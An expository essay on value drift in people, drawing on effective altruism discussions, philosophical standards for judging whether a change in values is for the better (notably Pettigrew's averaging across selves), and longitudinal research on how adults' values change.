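# Value drift: when changes in values are for the better, and how well people can judge their own morality

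## What is value drift?

Value drift is change over time in what a person or community values. Most writing that uses the term comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out from evidence and argument how to do the most good, and then do it. Many of them want to know how to prevent value drift. Whether to prevent it depends on an older question: when someone's values change, do they become better or worse, and can that person tell?

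In the discussion of his *Empirical data on value drift*, Joey Savoie (2018) described a fictional case based on people he had known in the effective altruism movement. Alice discovers the movement in her first year of college. She joins the student group, pledges a tenth of her income to charity and spends a summer interning at an effective altruism organisation. The group suffers while she is away, and during a hard year of coursework she puts her studies ahead of reviving it. She begins a relationship with a man who does not share her interest in charity. When she graduates she takes a consulting job, telling herself that it will build skills and that she can donate from her salary. She also knows that her boyfriend's family would prefer her to have a normal career. She spends her first pay cheques on moving out and puts the next ones towards six months' savings, and after that she always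 has some reason to wait. She ends up giving a little over one per cent. She now sees effective altruism as something she did in college, like a sport. Each decision made sense to her at the time, though she knows that her younger self would be disappointed.

### A broad definition and a narrow one

Savoie used "value drift" to mean that people "become less motivated to do altruistic things". He counted about half of his acquaintances as having drifted over five years, not including switches from one charitable cause to another. Other writers use the term for any change in values. Marisa Jurczyk compared the two definitions in *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?* (2019), while preparing an undergraduate thesis on the subject. Drift in the narrow sense seemed to her "almost certainly net-negative", but she was unsure about drift in the broad sense. Her thesis, *Value drift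 in the effective altruism movement* (2019), uses a definition between these two: a change in one's values, particularly from altruistic values toward the ones society expects.

The choice of definition matters because a narrow one can settle in advance whether value drift is bad. Darius Meissner (2018), in *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle drift*, applies his terms to changes that make a person "lose most of the expected altruistic value" of their life, and he excludes switching to an equally or more effective cause. No evidence could show that drift, defined this way, does good on the whole.

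Even so, the narrow definition only partly settles whether a change in values is for the worse. Suppose a man who gave away half his income marries, has children, and now gives a tenth. He does less for strangers, but many people would deny that his values have got worse, and some would say they have improved. Asking whether changes in values are improvements requires the broad definition, which leaves the answer open.

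### Where the term comes from

The term began in discussions of AI safety. Jurczyk's *A Qualitative Analysis of Value Drift in EA* (2020) traces it to the rationalists, an online community interested in clear reasoning that overlaps with effective altruism. An early use is in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI that becomes able to improve itself. Its haphazard early changes make it more capable overall but "may introduce value drift", so its aims may change. Later it becomes clever enough to guarantee the effects of its revisions, and whatever aims it has at that point stay fixed for ever. Stephen Omohundro, quoted beside Yudkowsky in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, argued that a self-modifying system would have reason to make its objectives explicit, because objectives only implicit in a complex program would probably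 not survive modification.

The case against drift is easy to make for machines, because the builders had certain aims in mind and a machine that departs from them has gone wrong. People have no such specification, and it is less obvious why the values someone holds at twenty should have authority over the ones she holds at forty. LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, nevertheless covers both people and AI systems in a single entry, *Value Drift*.

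In *Value Deathism* (2010), Vladimir Nesov gave a reason for treating sudden and gradual changes in values alike. In either case, he argued, future agents with different values will not shape the world according to ours, so by our values it will be worse than it could have been. He was answering the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expected human values to keep evolving as they always have, and the economist Robin Hanson, who thought it "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to deviate from ours, as ours have from our ancestors'. Nesov compared this attitude to that of people who persuade themselves that death is desirable because they cannot avoid it.

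Several of Nesov's readers replied that their present values already allow for change. One wanted decisions about the future to be made by people who had seen what it was like. Another asked whether anyone is worse off for having come to value sex at puberty. Nesov's argument holds for someone who cares only that certain outcomes come about, but it is much weaker for someone who also cares about learning. Anyone can also use the argument, and a convinced slaveholder could have used it word for word against abolition.

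Effective altruists adopted the term, and some people within the movement object to how it is used there. They complain that members speak of value drift only when someone moves away from effective altruism, never when a newcomer becomes more altruistic or when someone trades one altruistic value for another, and that members often mean only that a person has left the community. A reader of Toon Alfrink's *Against value drift* (2019) made the related point that becoming altruistic can also look like drift to people who still hold the convert's former values. In defence of the usage, most of these discussions take place among people who want to stay altruistic, and they naturally watch for the change they fear. That is a fair defence when the aim is practical advice, but it doesn't help someone who wonders whether the original commitment was right.

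### Four changes that look alike

An observer can see that Alice is not giving what she promised, but not why. Her ultimate values, the things she cares about for their own sake, may have changed. Or she may have changed her mind about the facts, or her circumstances may have made giving harder. Or she may still think she should give but fail to do it.

Changes of value and changes of factual belief are especially hard to separate, as an example in *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* (2022) makes plain. Two billionaires, April and Autumn, fund a malaria charity. Both have passed over research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They give that research a 0.001 per cent chance of working and rate success as equal to saving 10 billion lives, so that its expected value is 100,000 lives, less than the malaria charity offers. Later both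 switch to funding it. April has come to think that the chance of success is 10 per cent. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.001 per cent, but moral arguments about the long-term future have persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Each of them now expects a billion lives from the research:

- April: 10% × 10 billion = 1 billion
- Autumn: 0.001% × 100 trillion = 1 billion

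They will therefore make the same grants, though April has revised a belief about the world and Autumn a belief about what matters. Any action fits many combinations of probability and value, so telling them apart takes evidence beyond the action itself. Historical changes can be ambiguous in the same way. One of Nesov's readers pointed out that earlier generations disapproved of lending money at interest, and guessed that those generations would have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work in a modern economy. If so, much of the change was in what people knew about credit.

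Meissner uses the term "lifestyle drift" for changes in a person's life that make it harder to act on values they still hold. His examples include buying a larger house and having a fancier wedding, which look at least as much like new priorities as like obstacles. Savoie gives a clearer example of a vegetarian who moves somewhere that makes the diet harder to keep, and gives it up while still thinking it right. Mistaking one kind of drift for the other can do harm. A mother who replied to Savoie wrote that after she had a baby, other effective altruists kept assuming she no longer cared about having a high impact, while nobody asked the child's father whether he wanted to stay at home. People in the movement often hear about opportunities informally, so those who seem to have lost interest stop hearing about them, which can make the assumption come true.

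People also disagree about whether a change is in someone's values or only in their circumstances. One participant in the discussion of *Against value drift* worried that living in the San Francisco Bay Area, where extremes of wealth are always in view, was making them less frustrated by inequality. Another replied that only the participant's circumstances had changed, because someone whose values had changed would not be worried. The first participant then asked whether someone who feels concern for distant people but stops donating to them still values their welfare as much as before. The worry shows that something has survived, but it may be only the wish to be someone who cares about inequality, while the caring itself fades.

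That leaves weakness of will, or acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Savoie treats drift largely as weakness of will. He compares it to the difficulty of staying a healthy weight, and recommends measures that remove temptation, such as automatic donations. One reader doubted the comparison. A parent who has cut his giving from half to a tenth would probably say, unlike a failed dieter, that the causes still matter and that his family now matters more.

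That exchange produced a rough test based on regret. In a plain case of weak will, the person regrets the outcome and would have regretted it in advance. The parent may regret nothing, and his earlier self might not have minded either if he had foreseen the family. A second reader added the case that really troubles people, in which the earlier self would be dismayed by the change but the later self is content with it, and perhaps claims to have grown wiser. The test can show that two stages of a life disagree, but not which of them is right. By this measure Alice is closest to value drift proper, since her college self would object and her present self does not seem to mind much. But her postponed donations look like weak will, and her new relationship was a change in circumstances. In real life these overlap, and one can lead to another, as when someone gives up a practice for convenience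 and later stops believing in it.

### Kinds of change in values

Jurczyk, who interviewed eighteen effective altruists, distinguishes two ways a person's values themselves can change. In hierarchical value drift, the person keeps the same values but ranks them differently. In transformative value drift, the person loses a value or gains a new one. Most of the conflicts her interviewees described were about ranking. One would gladly have given more than a tenth of their income, but not if it meant giving up things meant for their children. Alice's change is probably hierarchical too, since nothing in the story suggests that she became indifferent to people in need.

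Jurczyk also separates abstract values, such as happiness, from concrete ones, such as animal welfare or global health. A person's concrete values can change while their abstract ones stay the same. Jurczyk cites *Some Do Care*, a study in which the psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed people with exceptional moral commitment. These people continued to value helping others, but their ideas about how to help changed. Someone might start with prayer and evangelism, move on to service, and end up in political activism. Half of Jurczyk's own interviewees had at some point changed the cause they worked on.

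Some concrete values may not be values at all. In *The EA movement's values are drifting. You're allowed to stay* (2022), Jurczyk argued that the movement was coming to care more about the far future, take more risks and be less impartial, and that some members might leave to keep their own values. A commenter replied that these were strategies that followed from core values such as truth-seeking and maximising impact. On that reading, the movement had changed its mind much as April did. The reply is plausible for risk-taking but less so for impartiality, because Jurczyk's complaint there was that money was going to luxuries for members.

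Nicholas Rescher drew similar distinctions in 1967, long before the term value drift existed, and Philip Nickel's *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (2025) revives his scheme. It includes both of Jurczyk's kinds, under the names "rescaling" and "acquisition and abandonment", and three others. A value can become more or less common among the members of a society. People can extend a value to new things, as when concern about cruelty expands to include animals. They can also change the standard by which they measure success, which Rescher called restandardisation. People can easily overlook this last kind in themselves. For example, Alice may value generosity as much as ever but now think that giving one per cent is generous.

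### Moral realism and anti-realism

Whether any of these changes is an improvement depends partly on what morality is. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, slavery was wrong even in societies where everyone approved of it. A change in values can then bring people closer to the truth or further from it, much as a change in beliefs about the age of the earth can.

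Moral anti-realists deny that there are mind-independent moral truths of this sort. They can still condemn slavery and prefer one set of values to another, but their standard has to come from people's attitudes, such as the values they hold now or would hold if they knew more and thought for longer.

Both outlooks seem to appear in the replies to Jurczyk's 2019 question. One person wrote that drift toward "the right values", which he identified with effective altruism, is good and drift away from them is bad. Another called talk of better values confused, because we judge states of affairs by our values and have no further standard by which to judge the values themselves. The wording is weak evidence of anyone's theory, since a person who speaks of the right values may mean only the ones she endorses. Scholars of moral progress are similarly divided. Nickel contrasts realists, who think humanity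 has gradually approached universal moral truths, with pragmatists such as Philip Kitcher, who think progress means moral arrangements becoming more stable and more widely acceptable.

### Judging one's character and judging one's standards

Jurczyk thinks that people are poor judges of their own morality, which makes good and bad drift hard to tell apart. She reasons that values are by definition what a person considers important, so people must think their own values good, and even very immoral people probably believe that they serve some greater good. She expects people to notice lifestyle drift in themselves most easily, and a slide from ordinary decency into values that society condemns least easily. This is conjecture rather than a finding from her interviews, and her premise that people must think their own values good is too strong. People can care about status or comfort and wish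 that they cared less. For example, the interviewee who would not give more at the children's expense said, "I'm also selfish."

Her claim also covers two judgments. One is whether a person's character and conduct are good by her own standards, and the other is whether those standards are right. Someone may be accurate about one and badly wrong about the other. An inquisitor might know exactly how faithfully he has followed his principles but never suspect that they are wrong, while a hypocrite with excellent principles might greatly overrate how well he follows them.

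Evidence about how someone behaves may not show whether their standards are right. Alice's bank statements would show whether she had kept her pledge, and her friends could tell her whether she had become less generous, but neither would settle how much a person in her position ought to give. And if her standards have slipped along with her giving, she can truthfully say that she lives up to them, just as she would have in college.

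## By what standard can a change in values be called better?

When a person's values change, the change usually looks bad by the old values and good by the new ones. Alice would call her own change a loss at nineteen and might call it a gain at thirty. Each judgment follows almost automatically from the values she holds at the time, so neither is much evidence that the change was good or bad. Brewer, in some notes on the subject, asks "By whose lights?" Brewer thinks moral progress so far has been good and expects further changes in values to be good in some sense, but is not sure about waving a wand to bring them about now.

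There are exceptions. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about making decisions when one's values may change, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking a waste of time. Giang does not want to be like this. He wants to balance seriousness and joking as his friend Gail does, and he knows that spending time with her would gradually change him. By his present values, the change would be a gain. New values can also count against the choice that produced them. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single.

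But most of the changes people argue about are more like Alice's, and settling those arguments requires a standard. Philosophers have proposed at least four: a person's current values, a moral truth that does not depend on anyone's values, the values the person would have after ideal reflection, and the values of all her past, present and future selves taken together.

### Present values

The simplest proposal is to judge the change by the person's present values, since she has no others to judge with. A change can still count as better by this standard, because present values usually include a wish to avoid factual mistakes and may include, as Giang's do, a wish to value different things.

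The problem is that a person's present values change. Alice is right at nineteen to call the change a loss and right at thirty to call it a gain, and on this view her two judgments don't really conflict. Worse, any process that gives a person her current values counts as an improvement once it has finished. If a cult has replaced a woman's values with its own, she is correct, by this standard, to say that the cult improved her.

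A defender can reply that those of us outside the cult judge by our own values, and by those values it harmed her. This reply is consistent, and many anti-realists would be content with it. But it helps only onlookers, not a person who wonders whether her own values came about in a similar way.

It can also be hard to say what someone's present values are. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religious comfort, but who becomes terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. If Bill's values have changed and present values are the standard, he should send for one. Pettigrew doubts that they have changed. He thinks terror is pulling Bill away from values he still holds, just as chocolates can tempt someone who still cares more about her health. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who finds God after several days in front of Michelangelo's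 *Pietà* and is fatally injured soon afterwards. When Brenda asks for a priest, she seems to be acting on her own values, though she has held them only briefly. So anyone who makes present values the standard needs some way to distinguish a person's values from her passing states, and can't do so by how long she has had them.

### Moral truth

A moral realist can say that neither the earlier nor the later Alice decides whether her change was an improvement. It was one only if it brought her closer to the truth about how much well-off people owe to strangers. On this view, the woman in the cult can also be wrong about whether she has improved.

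The usual objection is that nobody could check a moral judgment against the truth. Both Alices got their values from friends, upbringing and circumstances, and it is unclear why any of these should lead to the truth. Whether people could check is a large but separate question. A standard can be correct even when it is hard to apply, just as whether a defendant committed the crime does not depend on what the jury can establish.

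I find a different objection more troubling for the realist: moral truth may leave most changes unjudged.

 

Pettigrew thinks a desire to kick puppies would be impermissible, but although he is an atheist, he does not think the same of religious believers' values. It is hard to believe there is a truth about exactly how serious Giang should be, or about how a new parent should rank an evening with friends against an evening with the baby. A realist can accept this and say that some changes make people better, some make them worse, and many do neither. This is reasonable, but it leaves the realist with firm verdicts on cruelty and slavery and few verdicts on the changes that are common in ordinary life.

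A person might also be unable to care about a moral truth, however long she thought about it. The philosopher Connie Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, according to *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Norlin, 1995), a review of her article of the same name. Rosati was writing about what is good for someone, not what is morally right, but people who share her view will want a standard that starts from the person's own concerns.

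### Idealised values

Idealised values are what a person would value after fuller information, clearer thinking and longer reflection. Philosophers developed the idea largely as an account of a person's good, and Norlin sums it up in the question "What would my fully informed self, my 'Ideal Advisor,' have me pursue?" By the same standard, a change in values is an improvement if it brings a person closer to what she would have valued on full reflection even without the change, and harmful if it alters what she would value on full reflection.

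Suppose a man stops eating meat after learning how farm animals live. If his earlier self would have done the same given the facts and time to think, the change has corrected a mistake. Now suppose a woman's concern for the poor fades because her new friends find it embarrassing. In the first year, a month of quiet thought would bring it back. Ten years later it might not, because the feelings she reasons from have changed too. Her indifference began as a mistake by her own standard, but that standard has shifted to support it, so she could not discover the mistake by reflecting.

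This example also shows a weakness in the proposal. The woman's change was harmful by the idealised values of her earlier self but not by those of her later self, so idealising the values doesn't settle the original question of which self's values to judge by. It would if reflection led both selves to the same values.

The values a person reaches through reflection may depend on the order of their experiences. Suppose Alice sets aside two years to think, spending one working in a malaria clinic and the other nursing her father. She might rank strangers and family differently depending on which she did first. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (David Sobel, 1994) raises a related difficulty. To compare the lives open to a person, an ideal adviser has to know what each would be like from the inside. But what it is like to live in a closed religious community may depend on never having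 lived any other way, and an adviser who remembers a hundred other lives cannot experience it like that.

Someone must also decide what counts as reflecting well, including whether a simple principle or a strong intuition should give way when the two conflict, and whether a person should trust what she thinks when calm over what she thinks when angry. Astronomers can prefer methods that have given right answers before, but here the method is supposed to determine the right answer, so there is nothing to test it against. If Alice chooses the method using her present attitudes, those attitudes go unexamined. Using her idealised attitudes instead would make the account circular, and her idealised self's approval would prove little, because a thoroughly brainwashed person would also approve of the process that shaped her.

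Rosati doubted that the fully informed self would have any authority even if one could specify it. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu reads her as arguing that the account identifies a person with their current motivations, though they may hold ideals that conflict with those motivations. For example, more information might leave Giang as serious as before, only better informed. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals can count among a person's motivations, so Giang's reflection would include his wish to be lighter as well as his seriousness. This reply makes room for the ideal, but it doesn't establish a single end point, because something still has to determine how much the wish and the seriousness should each count.

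Defenders of idealised values can accept that reflection has no single end point and still keep much of the standard. Alice might reach different values depending on how she reflected, but much of what she concluded may be the same. Hardly any way of reflecting would lead her to endorse torturing cats, or to keep giving to a charity that turned out to be fraudulent. If she moves away from values she would hold after nearly any such reflection, she has changed for the worse by a standard that is recognisably hers. Idealised values can't settle cases where different ways of reflecting would lead her to different conclusions, so there she has to decide for herself which of her possible selves to trust.

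### All of a person's selves

Pettigrew developed his own proposal while deciding whether to adopt a child. He knew that becoming a parent might change his values, and he could not see which values to use in choosing. He proposes thinking of a person as a group made up of their selves at different times, an idea he restated for general readers in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). The present self decides for the group, as a chief executive does for a company, and should take the other selves' values into account.

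The present self uses its own beliefs about what will happen, since it has the latest evidence and the other selves could not complain about its best attempt at the truth. They could complain if it consulted only its own values. So Pettigrew takes each self's utility, a number for how highly that self values the outcome, and averages these numbers using weights that add up to 1. When the outcome of each option is certain, the calculation is:

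value of an option = (past weight × past utility) + (present weight × present utility) + (future weight × future utility)

When the outcome is uncertain, one does this for every possible outcome, multiplies each result by its probability and adds them up.

His main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer for her local council. She wants some room to direct her own work. The conservation job offers a little of that and the police almost none. But people tend to take on the values of those they work with, and Aneri expects that police work would teach her to value conformity. With the numbers Pettigrew suggests, her selves rate the two lives as follows:

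| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The conservation job scores 6 whatever the weights. If all three selves count equally, joining the police scores (2 + 2 + 18) ÷ 3, or about 7.3, and Aneri should join. If her past and present selves get 0.4 each and her future self 0.2, joining scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 3.6 = 5.2, and she should not. In general, if the future self's weight is *w*, joining scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, which exceeds 6 only when *w* is above a quarter.

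The result also depends heavily on the figure of 18. When Pettigrew first describes the case, he supposes that police work would suit Aneri's later values only very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. With 7 instead of 18, the future self needs more than four-fifths of the total weight for police work to score higher. These comparisons also assume that one can measure different selves' satisfaction on the same scale. That assumption is controversial, and Pettigrew spends a chapter defending it.

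Pettigrew thinks past selves can deserve some weight. He disagrees with the philosopher Richard Brandt, who found it strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew asks us to imagine Roshni, whose grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let that hope count, even now that her grandmother is dead. Similarly, Blandine spent years practising and studying to become a musician, but lost interest two weeks ago and now wants to study physics. Her place at university depends on the work of past selves who wanted something else, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give their wishes some weight too.

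Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to future selves who share more of one's memories, beliefs and values. In his example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that in retirement he will want the money for other things. The older Fernando gets less weight because his values are so different, so the younger one should sign. The more strongly the older Fernando would want the money, the less he counts, because his values are then further from the younger man's. Pettigrew draws here on Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman who tries to bind his older self.

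Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the reverse case. Fernanda now wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give it to charity. If selves get more weight the closer their values are to one's present values, she should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to say that the retired Fernanda has morally better values and should count for more. She adds that Pettigrew's theory can easily accommodate this, because its rational requirements don't fix the weights and he never claimed to have listed every consideration that bears on them.

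That flexibility is a strength in a theory of decision, but it means that the average cannot be used to determine which values are better. If we give Fernanda's later self extra weight for being morally superior, we have already judged it superior by some other standard. The average also ranks whole lives rather than values. Aneri's life in the police scores well because one of her selves would be very satisfied with it, but that satisfaction does not show that she was right to start valuing conformity.

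### Values that a person cannot yet assess

Aneri has numbers to put in her table, but the philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people facing the largest choices have any. In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk based on her work, Paul (2014) imagines a one-time chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you it is amazing. But you can't know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and the people recommending it now have the preferences of vampires.

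An epistemic transformation teaches someone what an experience is like and how much she values it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of trying durian, a fruit whose taste nobody can know from description. A personal transformation changes someone's core preferences and goals, and the standard example is becoming a parent. A person's verdict on durian is good evidence of whether it suits the tastes she already had. A parent's or a vampire's verdict is harder to interpret, because the experience has also changed the preferences on which the verdict is based.

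Paul concludes that one cannot rationally make such choices by comparing how good the experiences would be. Bykvist (2015), reviewing her book *Transformative Experience*, summarises her alternative as the view that one can choose rationally only if one values discovering what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out well. This seems too strict if the question is merely what to expect. Aneri has read psychological studies about how jobs change people, which could support a rough estimate of how satisfied she would be. Paul replies that someone who decides by statistics about other people is no longer choosing from her own point of view. But even a perfect forecast of Aneri's satisfaction would not show whether the values she would acquire were worth having.

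Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who try to acquire a value they cannot yet grasp. A student who finds classical music dull takes a class because she suspects she is missing something. She gets through the listening with lesser motives, such as wanting a good grade or promising herself chocolate, and knows that someone who loved music would have different reasons. Callard thinks that such a person acts rationally on reasons she only partly understands, and that people usually acquire new values through long effort like this rather than all at once.

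If Callard is right, a change can be an improvement by a person's old values even though she could not have said beforehand what was good about the new ones. The student already regarded her indifference to music as a deficiency. This isn't true of Alice, who never set out to become someone who gives one per cent, or of Aneri, who expects to value conformity but does not aspire to. But aspiring to a change doesn't prove that it is for the better. A timid man who admires a gangster might work patiently at learning to enjoy frightening people, and he too would feel that he was coming to appreciate something he had missed.

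### Being content afterwards

People can be glad of a change that was not for the better, so asking them afterwards is an imperfect test, even if they often could not have judged the change in advance. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives the classic reason for caution. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when people stop wanting something because they cannot have it, without realising that this is why. A woman whose family would never let her study may come to feel that she has no interest in books. Her real contentment is poor evidence that she is better off without an education. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from those that come from learning or from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the option becomes available,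 whereas someone who has learned what she likes by trying both city and country life may go on preferring the country wherever she lives.

Pettigrew gives a case in which a person's later gladness about a choice is understandable but does not justify it. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, but she will have a different child. She knows that if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and be glad she did not wait.

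He argues that Deborah's reasoning goes wrong in two ways. It ignores what she values now, and it judges both outcomes by the values of the mother she would become by conceiving now. She should instead compare how that mother would value her own life with how the mother who waited would value hers. Deborah would love either child equally, so this comparison favors neither choice, and her present preference for a healthy child decides the matter.

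The same difficulty affects public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may "nudge" people, steering their choices without forbidding anything, if those people would judge the result to be good for them. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) reports Paul and Sunstein's objection that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

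Pettigrew's average is also vulnerable to this problem, because satisfaction that comes from adaptation still raises the score of a life. He compares Aneri's decision to a choice between reducing the oppression in the world and changing one's values to make peace with it. Giving less weight to selves with distant values protects somewhat against one large change, but less against a slow one, in which each self is close enough to the next for its wishes to count heavily.

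This doesn't show that contentment is a bad sign. People who come to terms with a loss sometimes discover that what they lost mattered less than they had thought. Telling such a discovery apart from sour grapes requires knowing how the change came about and whether it would last if the lost option became available again.

### Four verdicts on one case

Pettigrew mentions in passing that Aneri might have to enforce a law she thinks immoral if she becomes a police officer. Suppose she joins the police, enforces that law for ten years and gradually stops minding. She now thinks an officer should not second-guess the law, and she is happy in her work.

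| Standard | Is the change for the better? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | No, when she joins; yes, ten years later | When she is judging |
| Moral truth | No if the law is unjust; yes if her objection was mistaken and obeying the law is right | Whether the law is in fact unjust |
| Idealised values | No if full reflection when she joined would have upheld her objection | Whether different ways of reflecting agree |
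| All her selves | The police life scores higher if her future self has more than a quarter of the weight | How she sets the weights |

The last row uses the numbers from the earlier table and ranks the two careers rather than Aneri's old and new opinions of the law.

The standards come closest to agreeing if Aneri stopped minding because of a factual mistake. Perhaps her superiors told her, falsely, that the law protected children. A realist who thinks the law unjust will say that she moved away from the truth. An anti-realist can say that she moved away from what she would have valued had she known the facts, and Aneri may say the same when she finds out. If she knew all along what the law did and got used to it, her later self may have no regrets even after long reflection. The realist can still say that she got worse, but the anti-realist can say so only by judging her from some standpoint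 other than her present one, such as her earlier ideals or the onlooker's own.

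## How much do people's values change, and do they expect it?

Aneri can weigh her future self's values only if she has some idea of what they will be. Psychologists have followed adults for a decade or more to see how much their values change, and have separately asked people how much they expect their values to change.

Most of this research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Self-transcendence, which covers care for those close to us and for people in general, lies opposite self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement. Openness to change, which includes independence and excitement, lies opposite conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition. Researchers ask people to rate how important each value is in their lives. They often subtract a person's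 average rating from each answer, so that the scores reflect priorities and not a tendency to rate everything as important.

### Rank order and averages

Researchers report both the shift in a group's average rating of a value and the correlation between earlier and later ratings, which measures how well people keep their rank order, because values can be stable by one measure and not by the other. Suppose a hundred people rate the importance of helping others at 25 and again at 45. If everyone's rating rises by one point, the average changes, but the two sets of ratings correlate perfectly because those who cared most at 25 still care most. If half the ratings rise by one point and half fall by the same amount, the average stays the same, but many people change rank.

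Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Across all the values, the average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first survey and the last.

People's values probably change less over twelve years than a correlation of 0.44 suggests. The correlation had already fallen to 0.53 after a couple of years, and it fell only a little further over the next ten. Lasting change builds up with time, whereas noise in the answers, such as a bad mood or a different reading of a question, lowers the correlation straight away. If noise lowers every correlation by the same proportion and lasting change accumulates steadily, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between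 people's underlying values in 2008 and in 2020. This estimate is rough, and it treats real changes that come and go within a year or two as noise.

Better questionnaires should then give higher correlations, and they seem to. Leijen and colleagues had to reconstruct Schwartz's values from an older list of items, with only one item, "social recognition", for power. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) used a questionnaire designed for Schwartz's scheme and found higher correlations over four years, even though its respondents were in their twenties, when values should be least settled.

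| People surveyed | Time between answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 270 young adults | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 |
| 1,599 Dutch people | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 |
| The same Dutch people | 12 years | 0.44 |
| 242 German peace activists | about 3½ years | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| West German general population | 2 to 9 years | 0.32 to 0.72 |

The German figures come from *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), which followed the activists for 18 years and used 26 years of data on the general population.

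Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed answers from 10,860 people in the same Dutch panel. They report that about half of all the variation came from the same people answering differently at different times. Differences in how fast individuals moved steadily in one direction accounted for only one or two per cent of the variation. Much of the rest of the change in people's answers may be noise or passing fluctuation, so the result doesn't mean that people replaced half their values.

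Young adults' values change most. In the study by Leijen and colleagues, the correlation between people's values twelve years apart was 0.34 for those born between 1980 and 1992, compared with 0.47 for those born in the two decades after the Second World War, though the younger group included only 106 people. The pattern fits Alice, whose values began to change in college, but older people's values changed too.

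### Which way the averages move

In the youngest Dutch group, concern for others, independence and security became more important over the twelve years, while excitement and power became less important. Smallenbroek and colleagues found something similar in Germany. Between their late twenties and their mid-forties, the importance the peace activists gave to self-transcendence rose slightly, from 6.19 to 6.41 on a scale from 0 to 8, and the importance they gave to conservation rose more, from 4.67 to 5.16. Both also rose in the general population, and self-enhancement fell in both groups.

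The labels can mislead. The survey of the general population measured conservation by asking how important it was to have a happy partnership and children. A rise in that score between the ages of 21 and 45 is unsurprising, and most people wouldn't call it growing conservative. The activists, however, rated social order, politeness and respect for tradition, and their scores also rose.

These averages are mildly reassuring if you think concern for others is better than concern for status. But they are based on what people say is important, so a survey like this would probably miss Alice's change if she still values generosity and has only lowered her standard for it.

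It is also hard to tell how much of the difference between old and young people's values comes from ageing. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, found that older New Zealanders cared more than younger ones about tradition and stability. Yet Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that individuals in the same study became less conservative over its three years. Young Dutch people value pleasure and comfort more than their elders do, but Leijen and colleagues found no change in this value within any generation, so they attribute the difference to when people were born. Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute more of the age differences to ageing. Researchers cannot fully separate the effects of ageing and year of birth with these data, because a person's age is the date of the survey minus the year of birth, and nobody in the panel has yet been followed from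 youth to old age.

### The end of history illusion

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued in *The End of History Illusion* that people do not see changes in their values coming. In their study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, people of every age recalled considerable change over the past ten years but expected much less over the next ten.

To study changes in values, researchers recruited 2,717 adults through the website of a popular television show. Everyone rated the importance of Schwartz's ten values. Some people, chosen at random, then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they thought they would ten years later. The researchers averaged the size of the differences across the ten values, ignoring their direction. They then compared people's forecasts with the memories of people ten years older, such as how much 30-year-olds expected to change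 by 40 with how much 40-year-olds thought they had changed since 30. People expected less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap narrowed with age but was still there among people over 50.

This is a weak test because nobody in it was measured twice. It compares one group's forecasts with how much a different group, the 40-year-olds, remember changing. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, the gap will appear even when the forecasts are perfect, and people sometimes do exaggerate. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (Guo and Spina, 2019) describes research in which college students rated their past selves below their present ones although they had not improved. In another study, students who had taken a skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had reported at the time.

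Quoidbach and colleagues foresaw this objection and tried to answer it for personality, using data on 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of similarity where 1 means no change, the two tests scored 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, present and remembered personality scored 0.51, while present and predicted personality scored 0.65. People thus seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little.

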